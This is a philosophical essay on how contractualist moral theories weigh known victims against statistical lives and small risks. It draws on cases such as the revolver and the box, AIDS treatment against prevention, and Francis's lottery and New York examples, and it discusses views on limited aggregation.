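Giving up Equal Treatment may be less of a loss than Steuwer supposes. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that ex post contractualists have reasons of their own to reject it. Suppose you must choose between two acts. In Gun, you pull the trigger of a revolver pointed at someone. One of its six chambers holds a bullet, and the cylinder has already been spun. In Box, you press a button that destroys a closed box, which has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is one-sixth either way, so the principle requires you to treat the acts alike, perhaps by tossing a coin.

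Zameska would press the button. Contractualists care about justification because they value a relationship with actual people, and they use standpoints only to represent people whose identity they do not know. The standpoint of the person facing the revolver is definite because someone certainly occupies it, while the standpoint of the person in the box is indefinite because the box may be empty. If someone is in the box, the two people have equal complaints, and either act is justifiable. If the box is empty and you pull the trigger, you have endangered an actual person to protect nobody. Pressing the button is therefore never less justifiable than pulling the trigger, and sometimes it is more so.

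This distinction differs from Steuwer's. The cylinder has stopped spinning and the box is either full or empty, so in both cases the facts are fixed and only your knowledge is incomplete. Zameska would also give the same answer if a random quantum process decided whether the revolver fired, because the person in front of it, though luckless rather than doomed, would still certainly exist.

Suppose, however, that the box has a 1 in 6 chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska's argument still seems to imply that you should press the button. Zameska replies that Equal Treatment would not help here, since the expected losses are no longer equal, and that contractualists have trouble with numbers anyway. This reply is too quick, because many contractualists let numbers break the tie when complaints are equal, and that would save the hundred. But if a definite complaint takes priority over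 an indefinite one, there is no tie to break. Zameska suggests that contractualists might discount an indefinite complaint by the chance that its standpoint is empty. Each person in the box would then have a sixth of a complaint against death, and a contractualist who allows limited aggregation could add the hundred complaints together.

A more basic problem, close to Mahtani's, is that although "the person facing the revolver" certainly exists, "the person the revolver will kill" has only a 1 in 6 chance of existing, exactly like "the person the button will kill". Zameska considers the possible contents of the box but not the possible positions of the bullet. If we consider both, there is a 5 in 36 chance that the bullet is in line and the box is empty, so that pressing the button would be better. There is an equal chance that the bullet is out of line and the box is full, so that pressing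 the button would kill someone and spare the other person only a harmless click.

Zameska can answer that you owe the person facing the revolver a justification even if it would not have fired. That seems true. But if it would not have fired, that person can complain only of the risk, and most ex post contractualists do not think risk alone is grounds for complaint.

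## AIDS treatment or prevention: known patients against statistical lives

Doctors can usually name the patients who will die without a drug, but not the people whom a prevention programme will save from catching the disease. Ethicists call the people in this second group statistical lives. Some of them will certainly die without the programme. Governments and aid donors have had to choose between AIDS treatment and prevention when there was too little money for both. Frick discusses this choice in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, where he examines an argument by Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler.

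HIV gradually destroys white blood cells that the immune system needs. An untreated patient is likely to die within five years once her count of these cells, the CD4 count, falls below 350 per cubic millimetre (IMF 2015). Antiretroviral drugs can give her a nearly normal life, but she has to keep taking them. Condoms and male circumcision protect people who do not have the virus, often at a lower cost per life saved.

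Stover (2011), in *Treatment*, put annual spending on AIDS at $15 billion, new infections at about 7,000 a day and deaths at two million a year. UNAIDS and the World Health Organization counted more than five million people on AIDS drugs at the end of 2009, about a third of those who needed them most urgently.

According to Physicians for Human Rights, many officials at the World Health Organization and the United Nations held early in the epidemic that money was much better spent on prevention, with palliative care for the dying where possible. The economist Emily Oster wrote in *Forbes* in 2005 that "the same dollars spent on prevention would save more lives". The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that she took both the budget and the price of the drugs as fixed. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had already rejected that assumption. Its *Costing AIDS prevention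 alone simplistic*, a reply to cost comparisons that *The Lancet* published in 2002, argues that prices and resources can change and that treatment itself helps prevention. Prices did fall, and by the early 2010s a year's supply of a recommended drug combination cost as little as $169.

These replies weaken Oster's claim about AIDS, but the moral question remains because even a larger budget is limited. Successful treatment makes the shortage worse, since patients who live longer need drugs for longer. Mead Over warned in 2008 that the rising cost of lifelong treatment, combined with neglect of prevention, could take up half of the American foreign aid budget by 2016. Spending never came near that share, but the problem is real. *From Death Sentence to Debt Sentence*, an article in the IMF's magazine, calls it abhorrent to stop treatment when funds run out, because stopping "ends the lives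 of identifiable people". Money promised to today's patients is therefore not available to people who fall ill in ten years' time.

Early treatment also makes patients less likely to infect others. Frick thinks this "treatment-as-prevention" is scientifically promising but does not remove the ethical problem of choosing between treatment and prevention. A clinic short of pills may still have to choose between a woman whose CD4 count is below 350 and a healthier man who might otherwise infect several people. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, argue that scarce pills should not go to prevention at the expense of treatment.

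Suppose a ministry can either keep 1,000 known patients on drugs for life or run a prevention programme among five million healthy adults. The programme would cut each adult's risk of dying of AIDS by 1 in 1,000, saving about 5,000 lives. As before, an early death counts as a loss of 10 points. If we judge by prospects, each patient's complaint against prevention is 10 and each healthy adult's complaint against treatment is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so the ministry should buy the drugs. If we judge by outcomes, somebody has a complaint of 10 whichever option the ministry chooses. Most contractualists break such a tie by the number of people with that complaint, which favours prevention. A utilitarian would also choose prevention, because it avoids a loss of 50,000 points and treatment avoids a loss of 10,000.

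### Ted and the eight hundred

Francis (2024) presents a simpler case with a much wider gap between the numbers in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Eight million New Yorkers will enter a lottery that picks 800 of them at random to be killed. You can save either the 800, whoever they turn out to be, or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly be killed.

Each New Yorker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the lottery, so her discounted complaint against saving Ted is 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001. Ted's complaint against saving the 800 is 10. An ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one at a time must therefore save Ted. Allowing limited aggregation doesn't change this if a complaint of 0.001 is too slight to count against a complaint of 10. A lottery with eight billion people and 800,000 deaths would give the same result, because each person's complaint would still be 0.001.

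Francis accepts that it may matter somewhat that Ted is doomed while each New Yorker runs only a small risk. But it can't matter enough to justify saving one person instead of 800. If you save Ted, it is certain that 800 New Yorkers will die, and each of them will lose as much as Ted would have. Besides, an ex ante contractualist saves Ted only because you have to decide before the draw. If you could wait until after it, you would know who the 800 were. Each of them would then have a complaint of 10, and an ex ante contractualist who lets numbers break ties would save them.

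Francis then imagines a much larger case, in which one quintillion inhabitants of Andromeda, all with the same moral status as human beings, will enter a lottery that kills one trillion of them. You can either prevent the lottery or save Ted's left hand. Each Andromedan's risk of death is one in a million, so her complaint is 0.00001. If losing a hand is as bad as losing the use of a leg, Ted's complaint is 2, and the ex ante contractualist must save the hand. Francis regards this as a reductio of the view.

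Measuring risks by objective chances, as Steuwer does, doesn't help, because Francis specifies that the lottery is indeterministic, so no New Yorker's fate is fixed before the draw. Steuwer accepts the consequence that the government may spin a wheel that would kill ten Californians rather than take Bob's leg, partly because he thinks the opposite judgement leads to circular preferences. Francis replies that people who believe in limited aggregation already have circular preferences in cases that involve no risk. That is a good reply for Francis, who accepts limited aggregation, but it is less likely to persuade a contractualist who rejects it and counts the circular preferences as another reason to do so.

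According to Francis, Steuwer also argues that we beg the question if we say that saving Ted results in 800 deaths, and that we should say instead that it leaves eight million people with a small chance of death. Francis answers that both descriptions are true, so we can legitimately appeal to the deaths. That seems right, but Steuwer can equally appeal to the fact that saving Ted lowers no New Yorker's chance of survival by more than 1 in 10,000. The case can't settle which fact matters more, but most people find 800 deaths very hard to disregard.

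### Why a known victim might come first

Brock and Wikler, by contrast, argue that all human lives have equal worth, so there is no sound moral basis for giving known patients any priority when other things are equal. On their view, if the ministry could save 1,000 patients with drugs or 1,001 people with prevention, it should choose prevention. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal 2015) likewise treats the stronger urge to help known victims as a bias that leads governments to favour treatment over prevention.

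An ex ante contractualist like Frick can grant that all lives have equal worth and still hold that some people have stronger claims to help than others. The drug takes a patient from a very high risk of death to a nearly normal life, while the prevention programme cuts a healthy adult's risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The drug therefore does about a thousand times as much for each recipient as the programme does for each healthy adult. Brock and Wikler could answer that the programme does just as much as the drug for each of the 5,000 people who would otherwise have died. The two sides would then again be disagreeing about whether to judge by prospects or by outcomes.

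Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, asks whether it is fair to spend the whole budget on cheaper prevention and leave infected patients with no hope. If the only worry is that patients have no hope, the ministry could reserve a tenth of the money for drugs and allocate them by lottery, giving each patient a 1 in 10 chance of living. But each patient's complaint would fall only from 10 to 9, so a small reserve would do little to satisfy an ex ante contractualist. The AIDS choice is also an example of the conflict John discussed between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk.

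Another argument appeals to solidarity. In a passage that Fried quotes, Parfit considers miners trapped underground whose rescue will cost more than safety measures that would prevent more deaths later. He thinks we have strong reasons to want the rescue, because attempting it expresses our concern for everyone in our community better than preventing the statistically predictable deaths of unknown people does. Fried also mentions Sarah Miller, who grounds our greater concern for known victims in the face-to-face relationship between someone in need and someone who can help.

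These arguments may justify some priority for the person in front of us, but it is hard to believe they justify saving Ted. The New Yorkers belong to a community too, and they are unlikely to feel that a government cares about everyone if it lets 800 of them die to save one man. Miller's argument applies better to a nurse at a patient's bedside than to an official who has met neither the patients nor the people at risk of infection.

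### Reasons of equity and reasons of well-being

Frick also does not think Ted should be saved whatever the consequences for others. His example is a miner called Gareth, who will almost certainly die in a collapsed shaft unless the mine's owners spend all their available money on rescuing him. They could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would reduce every other miner's risk of dying in a future accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Frick compares a mine with 100 other miners to one with a million.

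| | 100 other miners | One million other miners |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that safety work should prevent | 2 | 20,000 |
| Gareth's complaint against safety work | 10 | 10 |
| Strongest complaint against rescue, by prospects | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strongest complaint against rescue, by outcomes | about 10 | 10 |
| Frick's verdict | rescue Gareth | improve safety |

An ex ante contractualist must rescue Gareth in both mines, because 10 is greater than 0.2 whether there are a hundred other miners or a million. Frick thinks this is right in the small mine and wrong in the large one. He says ex post contractualists have the opposite problem, because the complaints tie in both mines and the safety work would save more people in each.

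Frick's solution is that contractualism describes only part of morality. Reasons of equity come from the complaints that individuals can make, and they generally favour known victims such as Gareth and Ted. Reasons of well-being come from the good an act does, whoever receives it. In the small mine, the reasons of equity are stronger. In the large one, the good of saving 20,000 lives outweighs them, so the owners should improve safety even though they owe it to Gareth to rescue him. Frick can likewise justify saving the 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted. But ex post contractualists could also appeal to reasons outside contractualism to justify rescuing Gareth in the small mine, as Rüger noted about the vaccines, so Frick's pluralism gives him no advantage over them.

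The mine cases don't settle what the ministry should do about AIDS. To save one man, Frick allows two expected deaths but not 20,000. In the illustrative case, prevention saves five times as many people as treatment. That ratio falls between those figures, so he needs some way to weigh the two kinds of reason against each other.

Seth Lazar, as Francis reports, points out that if we can simply add up reasons of well-being, enough headaches will outweigh a death. If a headache is a loss of 0.001 points, 10,001 headaches make up a greater loss than a death. Reasons of equity will still count against curing the headaches, but if 20,000 lives can override what the owners owe to Gareth, some number of headaches can override it too. The interests of Scanlon's football fans would also prevail if there were enough fans. Frick accepts that reasons of well-being must add up when lives are at stake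 on both sides, but not when headaches are at stake on one side and a life on the other.

Francis replies that an account of well-being that met this condition would closely resemble a full theory of limited aggregation under risk. It would already imply that we should save the 800 rather than Ted, and Jones rather than the football fans. Reasons of equity would then be unnecessary, and the simpler theory without them would be better.

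This objection only partly succeeds. Reasons of well-being can't explain why the owners of the small mine should rescue one man instead of preventing two deaths, so anyone who shares Frick's judgement about that mine still needs reasons of equity or something like them. Francis can reject the judgement or treat it as a matter of modest priority. But it is fair to ask Frick how his reasons of well-being combine, since that part of his theory decides what happens to the 800 New Yorkers. Francis's own answer is that small risks of death count even against certain deaths.

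### Objecting to the harm and to the risk

Suikkanen wants to reach Frick's verdicts in the two mine cases while staying within contractualism. On his proposal, risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism, people can object to the risk they ran as well as to the harm they suffered. This allows the size of a group to matter without adding up different people's complaints. Suppose we can save either Alex from death or a large group, including George, from paralysis. Any given person is much more likely to end up in George's position than in Alex's, so a principle of saving the one exposes people to a more serious risk than a principle of saving the many. If risks weigh heavily enough, George's paralysis and the risk he ran together outweigh Alex's death and the smaller risk Alex ran.

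Suikkanen mentions in a footnote a further consequence of the heavy weights that this view needs to favour Vaccine 2. A child he calls Stephen has a stronger complaint against Vaccine 1 than against Vaccine 2. If a point of risk counts five times, Stephen's complaint against Vaccine 1, which would have left him on crutches, is 2 + 5 × 2 = 12. His complaint against Vaccine 2, which failed to save his life, is 8 + 5 × 0.008 = 8.04. This is odd for a theory that judges by outcomes, because Stephen would have been better off with Vaccine 1.

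Suikkanen argues that the owners of the small mine should rescue Gareth because he would have an additional objection to being left in the shaft. Members of a community assure one another, often without saying so, that they will help in an emergency. Gareth could object both to his death and to being unable to rely on this assurance. A miner who dies in a later accident can't make the second objection, so it breaks the tie in Gareth's favour. In the large mine, Suikkanen thinks the risk favours preventing the later deaths instead. People would be in serious danger throughout their lives under a principle of rescuing known victims even when thousands would later die. A principle of rescue that applied only when two or three later deaths were at stake would add very little danger.

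This difference may be smaller than he suggests. Suppose every mine in a country has 101 miners, one of whom is trapped. If the owners always pay for safety work, each miner has about a 1 per cent chance of being trapped and abandoned and a further 1 per cent chance of dying later, or about 2 per cent in total. If they always attempt a rescue, each miner's risk is about 3 per cent. In a country with a single mine of a million and one miners, the risks are about 1 per cent with safety work and 3 per cent with rescue. Rescue therefore adds one percentage point of risk in the small mines and two in the large one. For Suikkanen to reach both verdicts, the broken assurance must be bad enough to outweigh one point of risk but not two. He can reply that choices like the small mine's are rare, but then his verdict depends on how often they arise.

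His explanation works less well for AIDS than for mine accidents. When a miner dies in a later accident, no one has refused to help him. But someone who catches HIV because the ministry bought drugs instead of condoms will fall ill slowly, go to a clinic and learn that earlier patients have used up the budget. She can make the same objection about broken assurances that those patients could have made if the ministry had chosen prevention. The tie-breaker that favoured Gareth therefore does not favour either group here.

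The remaining objection is to risk, and its strength depends on which group we use to measure the risk. Suikkanen treats risks as frequencies, and mainly considers people's risks as members of the general population. Yet to explain why a doomed child has a worse complaint than a luckless one, he relied on the child's higher risk as a member of a narrower group. He says that counting such risks would not substantially change his other conclusions, but it seems to change the case of Ted, who faces certain death if you save the 800. If risk has a weight of five, Ted's complaint is 10 + 5 × 10 = 60, against 10 + 5 × 0.001 = 10.005 for a New Yorker who dies. Even his complaint about losing a hand would be 2 + 5 × 2 = 12, and would win against a trillion Andromedans. Similarly, patients whose CD4 count is below 350 have faced near-certain death for years, and their complaints would outweigh those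 of any number of people who catch the virus later.

If Suikkanen counts only the risks of the general population, Ted's own risk is negligible, but he can still make Gareth's objection about assurances. If that objection is worth more than 0.005 points, Ted's claim prevails again. Suikkanen might answer that a New Yorker who lived under this principle would face many such choices over a lifetime, and that the small risks would add up. But if the lottery happens only once, his view has much the same trouble as the ex ante view, because both measure what each New Yorker risks, which is very little.

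This would probably not worry Suikkanen, since he leaves open how much risks should count. He says that whatever we think about saving one person or many, some version of his view will match our judgement. So the view doesn't have to forbid Vaccine 2. But if we choose how much weight to give risks so that the view fits our judgements about cases, those judgements are not evidence for it.

### Fried's doubts about mixing the two

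Fried had already argued against combining prospects and outcomes in other ways. The most common mixture counts a complaint in full when someone is certain to come to harm, especially a known person, and discounts it otherwise. Fried illustrates this with Frances Kamm's ambulance cases. Kamm would let a town's ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, but she would not let the town commit its drivers not to brake for a pedestrian when stopping would kill the five patients inside. The policy was in the pedestrian's interest when the town adopted it, but not once the ambulance is about to hit her. Kamm also thinks it might be reasonable to invest in headache cures instead of a cure for a rare fatal disease, but still wrong to let a patient die of that disease here and now to cure millions of headaches.

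For AIDS, this would mean that a ministry could fund prevention while everyone is healthy but must treat patients once they are ill. Lenman argues that the later moment takes priority, because if somebody could not accept a policy at some point, then plausibly it was never acceptable.

Fried objects that the answer then depends on when someone asks the question. Contractualists want to justify principles to particular people who know who they are, but this does not tell them when to seek those people's agreement. Suppose Jane agrees that a lifeguard should save five swimmers instead of one, but later turns out to be the one and wants to withdraw her agreement. She is the same person with the same values both times, so respect for individuals gives no reason to prefer her later answer. Contractualists need a further argument for preferring it, and Fried thinks most have never given one.

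Her point is more pressing in the choice between AIDS treatment and prevention. A pedestrian in front of an ambulance is an occasional emergency, but by Stover's figures some 7,000 people were catching HIV every day. Under a rule of treating known patients first, there will always be more known patients to treat, and if they take up the whole budget, prevention will never receive any money.

Another mixed view judges serious harms by outcomes and lets minor ones add up. Fried thinks any line between serious and minor harms will be arbitrary, since an hour of severe pain is hardly different from 59 minutes. She also points out that most risky activities could cause death, so nearly all of them would count as serious. The line makes no difference in the choice between AIDS treatment and prevention, because lives are at stake either way.

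Lenman suggests consulting both perspectives in every case. In his example, a careful lorry driver kills a child who has run into the road. The driver must be able to justify himself to the grieving parents, but they must make "due allowance" for what he could have known. Fried replies that if the parents may object only when the driver acted unreasonably on what he knew, their perspective after the event adds nothing. But if their loss can turn reasonable driving into wrongdoing, drivers can no longer use the theory to decide what to do.

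She gives a psychological explanation for why people favor known victims. The thought of someone's imminent death holds the attention of those who must carry out the policy as well as those who stand by and watch. When a rescue would cost only money or a little pleasure, refusing can seem inhuman, even if the total cost is large. Fried does not dismiss such feelings. If nobody will abide by a policy when the moment comes, policy-makers have to take that into account. How they should do so depends on whether people are answering different questions when the policy is set and when it must be carried out, or answering the same question inconsistently.

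She also thinks contractualists can protect known victims only because such cases are rare. If harms that are certain to happen were as common as accidental ones, she says, the burden on society of ignoring numbers would be unacceptable to everyone. AIDS comes close to that condition, with millions of known patients and millions more who will become patients. A ministry that expects its doctors to find it unbearable to turn patients away has a practical reason to set aside money for drugs. It also has a practical reason to start prevention early, because each infection prevented means one fewer patient to turn away.

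## One hundred certain deaths or a small chance of eight million

Whichever AIDS programme the ministry funds, people will die because it didn't fund the other. By contrast, money spent on preventing an unlikely catastrophe will probably save nobody. In Francis's example, one hundred Texans will certainly die unless you rescue them, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. You can rescue the Texans or remove the danger to New York, but not both, and you know all of these people by name. The expected number of deaths is 800 if you save the Texans and 100 if you protect New York. A government faces roughly this choice when it divides its budget between hospital care and preparations for a pandemic that may never come.

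A utilitarian protects New York. Someone who thinks numbers never count compares one Texan's certain death with one New Yorker's small risk, and saves the Texans. Otsuka suggested to Francis that even this person might defend a government that protects New York, because a general policy of saving the greater expected number is in everyone's interest beforehand. Many people find both theories too extreme and would add up some complaints but not others. Francis assumes this view, called limited aggregation, and asks what it implies about the Texans.

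### Which claims count

The best-known version is the Aggregate Relevant Claims View, which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed to explain two common judgements. As Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, describes them, we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, but one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. The view has four steps:

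1. Each person has a claim against being harmed, and a greater harm makes a stronger claim.
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest single claim that competes with it. Otherwise it does not count.
4. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

If a person loses 5 points from paraplegia and 10 from death, three cases of paraplegia outweigh one death. A headache, at a loss of 0.001 points, fails the third step, so a billion headaches have no weight when a life is at stake.

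Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking us to imagine being the person with the lesser claim and caring about ourselves as much as morality allows. I may use my own money to prevent my paraplegia even if a stranger will die without that money, so paraplegia is relevant to death. I may not let the stranger die to spare myself a headache, so a headache is not relevant. Voorhoeve also cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that headaches could not, 31 per cent said that neither could, and 4 per cent said that both could. He warns that the sample was unrepresentative.

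Voorhoeve applies the view only to choices whose results are certain, and as it stands it doesn't settle the New York case. Nobody knows whether the danger there will materialise, and there are eight million claims of 10 points if it does and none if it doesn't.

Some discount for improbability seems unavoidable. Lazar points out in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that it would be absurd to treat the tiny chance of killing someone on the way to the shops as though the death were certain. But the result depends on which steps the discount applies to. If it only reduces what each claim adds to the total in step 4, the New Yorkers win easily, because eight million claims of 0.001 make 8,000 points against the Texans' 1,000. If it also applies in step 3, a New Yorker's claim of 0.001 is no stronger than a claim against a headache, so we exclude it before adding up the claims, and the Texans win.

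### Eight hundred expected deaths in three forms

We can vary how the New Yorkers' risks are related while keeping each person's chance of death at 1 in 10,000. In the lottery that Francis set against Ted's life, exactly 800 of them die. If the risks are independent, almost certainly between 700 and 900 die. In the case of the Texans, either all eight million die or nobody does.

| | Exactly 800 die | Independent risks | All or none |
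|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in New York | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that anyone there dies | certain | practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each New Yorker's discounted complaint | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Complaint of the worst-off New Yorker | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Ex ante view saves | Texans | Texans | Texans |
| Ex post view saves | New Yorkers | New Yorkers | Texans |
| Expected-number rule saves | New Yorkers | New Yorkers | New Yorkers |

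The ex post verdicts here use Steuwer's Ex Post Discounting and then add up the relevant complaints. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, defends a different ex post rule, which permits an option if the expected strongest complaint against it is no stronger than the expected strongest complaint against the alternative. When exactly 800 New Yorkers will die, the two complaints tie at 10 and the rule permits either choice. With independent risks, the chance that no New Yorker dies is roughly 1 in 10^347, so the complaint against saving the Texans is a tiny amount less than 10. Read strictly, the rule then requires you to save the hundred Texans and leave about 800 New Yorkers to die. A sensible defender would presumably treat complaints this close as equal.

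The ex ante view and most ex post views agree about the Texans, though for different reasons. Otsuka, an ex post theorist, may be an exception. In the cases he discusses, he thinks all that matters is how many people each option can be expected to harm. Francis therefore says that Otsuka "might" protect New York, but does not say that he would, because none of those cases involves a small chance that anyone will be harmed at all. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, also argues that efforts to prevent catastrophes typically generate extremely weak claims on both ex ante and ex post views.

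Francis thinks both views are mistaken. He objects that the ex ante view would save Ted instead of the 800, and that the ex post view ignores the separateness of persons, which was the original reason for not adding up headaches.

### Bill's lottery ticket

In a lottery with a hundred million tickets, anyone holding the winning ticket dies. You can either stop the draw or prevent ninety-nine million other people from each breaking a finger. If Ted holds ninety-nine million of the tickets, he is almost certain to die, and someone who accepts limited aggregation should stop the draw. If Bill is the only entrant and holds a single ticket, you may prevent the broken fingers, since his risk is 1 in 100 million. Francis mentions that about one in every ten million American car trips involves a fatal injury, and nobody thinks it wrong to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital.

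Now suppose that ninety-nine million people hold one ticket each. The chance that somebody dies is again 99 per cent, so the ex post contractualist holds that you must stop this draw, just like Ted's. But everyone in it is in exactly Bill's position. Francis argues that the strength and relevance of one person's claim cannot depend on how many other people's similar claims we could satisfy along with it. If Bill's claim is too weak to rule out the claims against broken fingers when he is alone, it is still too weak when Joanna, Elizabeth and the rest join him. Since only individuals have claims, nothing else in the draw could rule out the claims against broken fingers.

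Otsuka would again point out that a real person will die, and would give that person a strong claim. Francis asks who that person is. Suppose that Bill's number would come up. If that is what makes his claim strong, his claim is just as strong when he is the only entrant, and we would have to know the result of the draw to tell whether we may help the people with broken fingers. If his claim is strong only when others are also in the draw, its strength depends on them after all.

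A defender of Otsuka might say that when the draw is truly random, somebody has the strong claim but there is no fact yet about who. Francis answers that each entrant, taken alone, definitely lacks a strong claim. If adding other entrants cannot change this, each of the ninety-nine million entrants in the large draw definitely lacks one too.

An ex post theorist could avoid the argument by comparing people's losses within each possible outcome and then weighting the results by probability. Nobody's claim would then depend on anyone else's ticket. The rule would also protect New York, because in the one outcome in 10,000 where the danger comes about, eight million deaths are weighed against a hundred. But it goes badly wrong in the draw where Ted holds nearly all the tickets. In the 1 per cent of outcomes where he survives, there is no death to outweigh the broken fingers, so they all count.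 If a broken finger counts as a loss of 0.01 points, they contribute 0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900 points, against Ted's 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The rule would leave him to a 99 per cent chance of death, and Francis knows of nobody who accepts it.

The ex post theorist's other option is to let the number of people affect the strength of a claim. Lazar already does this for reasons of his own. He agrees that I need not give up my legs to save one stranger's life, or my life to cure any number of headaches. But he thinks I can have a duty to give up saving both my legs if that would spare enough other people from losing one leg each. So what I can claim for myself sometimes depends on how many people are on the other side. Francis would ask how someone who says this can still refuse to add up headaches. Lazar can answer that he adds up only interests that are individually relevant. However, his view doesn't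 show that someone in the large draw has a stronger claim than Bill, because the other ticket-holders are on Bill's side.

### Three kinds of strength

Francis combines his two criticisms into an argument for protecting New York. When exactly 800 New Yorkers will die, we should save them rather than Ted, so each New Yorker's claim must be relevant to a claim against certain death. That claim would be equally relevant if only one New Yorker were at risk, because its relevance doesn't depend on other people's claims. For the same reason, it is still relevant if the New Yorkers would either all die or all survive. So even a small risk of a harm is relevant to the certainty of the same harm, and we should protect New York if enough people live there.

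Someone who judges by outcomes can object that most people would choose the 800 over Ted because 800 people are certain to die, whereas in the all-or-none case very likely nobody in New York will. The argument starts from the verdict about Ted, and it can extend that verdict to the all-or-none case only if people's claims alone explain the verdict. But Francis can reply that this objector still has to explain who has the strong claim in the draw with ninety-nine million tickets.

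Voorhoeve's test for decisions under certainty may also cause trouble if we extend it to risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death is roughly the risk of a thousand American car trips, and people take that many for reasons much less important than saving a stranger's life. If a New Yorker may not refuse such a risk when a stranger would die as a result, then on this test her claim is irrelevant to a Texan's. Francis relies on another test from the literature, under which a claim is irrelevant only if it would be disrespectful to cite it against the stronger one. Citing a headache to someone who is dying is disrespectful, but it doesn't seem disrespectful to tell the Texans that eight million people might have died.

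Bill's small risk of death must be strong enough to count against certain death, yet too weak to rule out other people's broken fingers. Francis solves this puzzle by separating three meanings of "strength". Aggregative strength is how much a claim adds to the total once it counts. Relevance-retaining strength is its ability to keep counting when it competes with stronger claims. Irrelevance-making strength is its ability to stop weaker claims from counting. Most writers have assumed that the three are always equal.

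On his "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance" view, a claim's aggregative and irrelevance-making strengths equal the person's expected loss, and its relevance-retaining strength equals the most she could lose.

| | Adds to the total | Keeps counting | Stops others counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Texan facing certain death | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A New Yorker with a 1 in 10,000 risk | 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 |
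| Ted with 99 million tickets | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Bill with one ticket | 0.0000001 | 10 | 0.0000001 |
| Someone facing a broken finger | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The New Yorkers' claims therefore still count against the Texans' and outweigh them by 8,000 to 1,000. Claims to avoid broken fingers do not count against Ted's claim, but they do count against Bill's. They also count against the claims of ninety-nine million people like Bill, which total only 9.9. So Francis would prevent the broken fingers in the large draw, although one entrant will almost certainly die.

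The view permits Frick's Vaccine 2, since no child has an overall claim against it. Some philosophers worry that if the world is chaotic enough, almost anything you do will eventually lead to somebody's death, and that on some ex post views no moderate benefit could then ever count. On Francis's view such benefits still count, because your act barely changes any particular person's prospects.

It also gives the same answer in the four cases where Steuwer sets Bob Johnson's leg against risks to forty million Californians. Whether the threat is dust, a wheel, guns or gas, the Californians' claims total 10 and Bob's is about 2, so he loses the leg. Francis must then use the small risk from an ambulance to decide which of two dying patients to save when their claims are otherwise equal. Steuwer thought this absurd, but it seems easy enough to accept, because the risk would rarely matter except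 to break a tie.

A more serious difficulty is that, on this view, a person's claim counts because of the worst that could happen to her, however unlikely. Suppose each football fan watching while Jones lies under the transmitter has a one in a billion chance of dying of a heart attack if the broadcast stops. The worst each fan could suffer is now death, so every fan's claim counts against Jones's. Their annoyance is added to the total along with the risk, and with enough fans it outweighs Jones's pain. Francis could respond by splitting each claim in two. The annoyance would then drop out as before, leaving a hundred million fans whose risks add up to a tenth of an expected death. It is reasonable to weigh that against Jones's pain. Small risks would still count on this version, which is what Francis most wants to defend.

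### Headaches and random deaths

Horton objects to how views like this treat victims nobody can identify. Suppose one Californian, picked at random from the whole state, will die unless you prevent it, but preventing it gives every Texan a migraine. If thirty million Texans each lose 0.001 points, their claims total 30,000. No single Californian has a claim strong enough to rule them out, so Francis's view requires preventing the migraines, as does the standard ex ante view. Horton finds it bizarre to give a known person's life absolute priority over migraines but let migraines outweigh an unknown person's life. He also thinks a theory that allows this doesn't really capture the conviction that deaths matter more than trivial harms, which is the reason for rejecting full aggregation.

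Francis replies that the cases differ morally because a known victim can complain of being abandoned to certain death and no Californian can. He also thinks the difference is intuitive, and his example is the screens in the backs of aeroplane seats. On one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and the market for these screens is between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to spending, making the screens kills 100 to 330 people a year. Hardly anyone finds it obvious that we should stop making them. But if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, stopping would seem much more urgent.

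The example is suggestive, but it changes more than whether we know who the victims are. The pollution deaths are a statistical share of a much larger toll, and the estimate depends on a crude assumption about spending. A fairer comparison would be a factory whose chemical killed a hundred people at random every year, with a coroner always identifying the victims afterwards. Many people would probably want to close that factory too.

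Horton supports his objection with an argument about repeated choices, which Wu sets out in three cases. In the first, you can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, at a one in a zillion risk of killing someone else. You should, since people drive to fetch aspirin for one another despite the small risk of killing someone on the way. In the second, a snap cures a zillion headaches and kills one random person out of another zillion. Defenders of limited aggregation usually say that you may not snap. In the third, you walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery whose winner will die. Each press is like the snap in the first case, so you may press them all, but the result is then the same as in the second case.

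Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, had already argued that it is inconsistent to accept tiny risks of death to cure headaches while refusing to let headaches outweigh a life.

Francis can avoid the problem in the corridor case, because on his view you should make the snap that cures a zillion headaches. But suppose that every button gives its ticket to Ted. Each press adds almost nothing to Ted's risk, so it seems permissible, but by the end of the corridor Ted is certain to die. On Francis's view, no number of headaches justifies that, so Francis still has to explain why a series of permissible steps can lead to an impermissible result.

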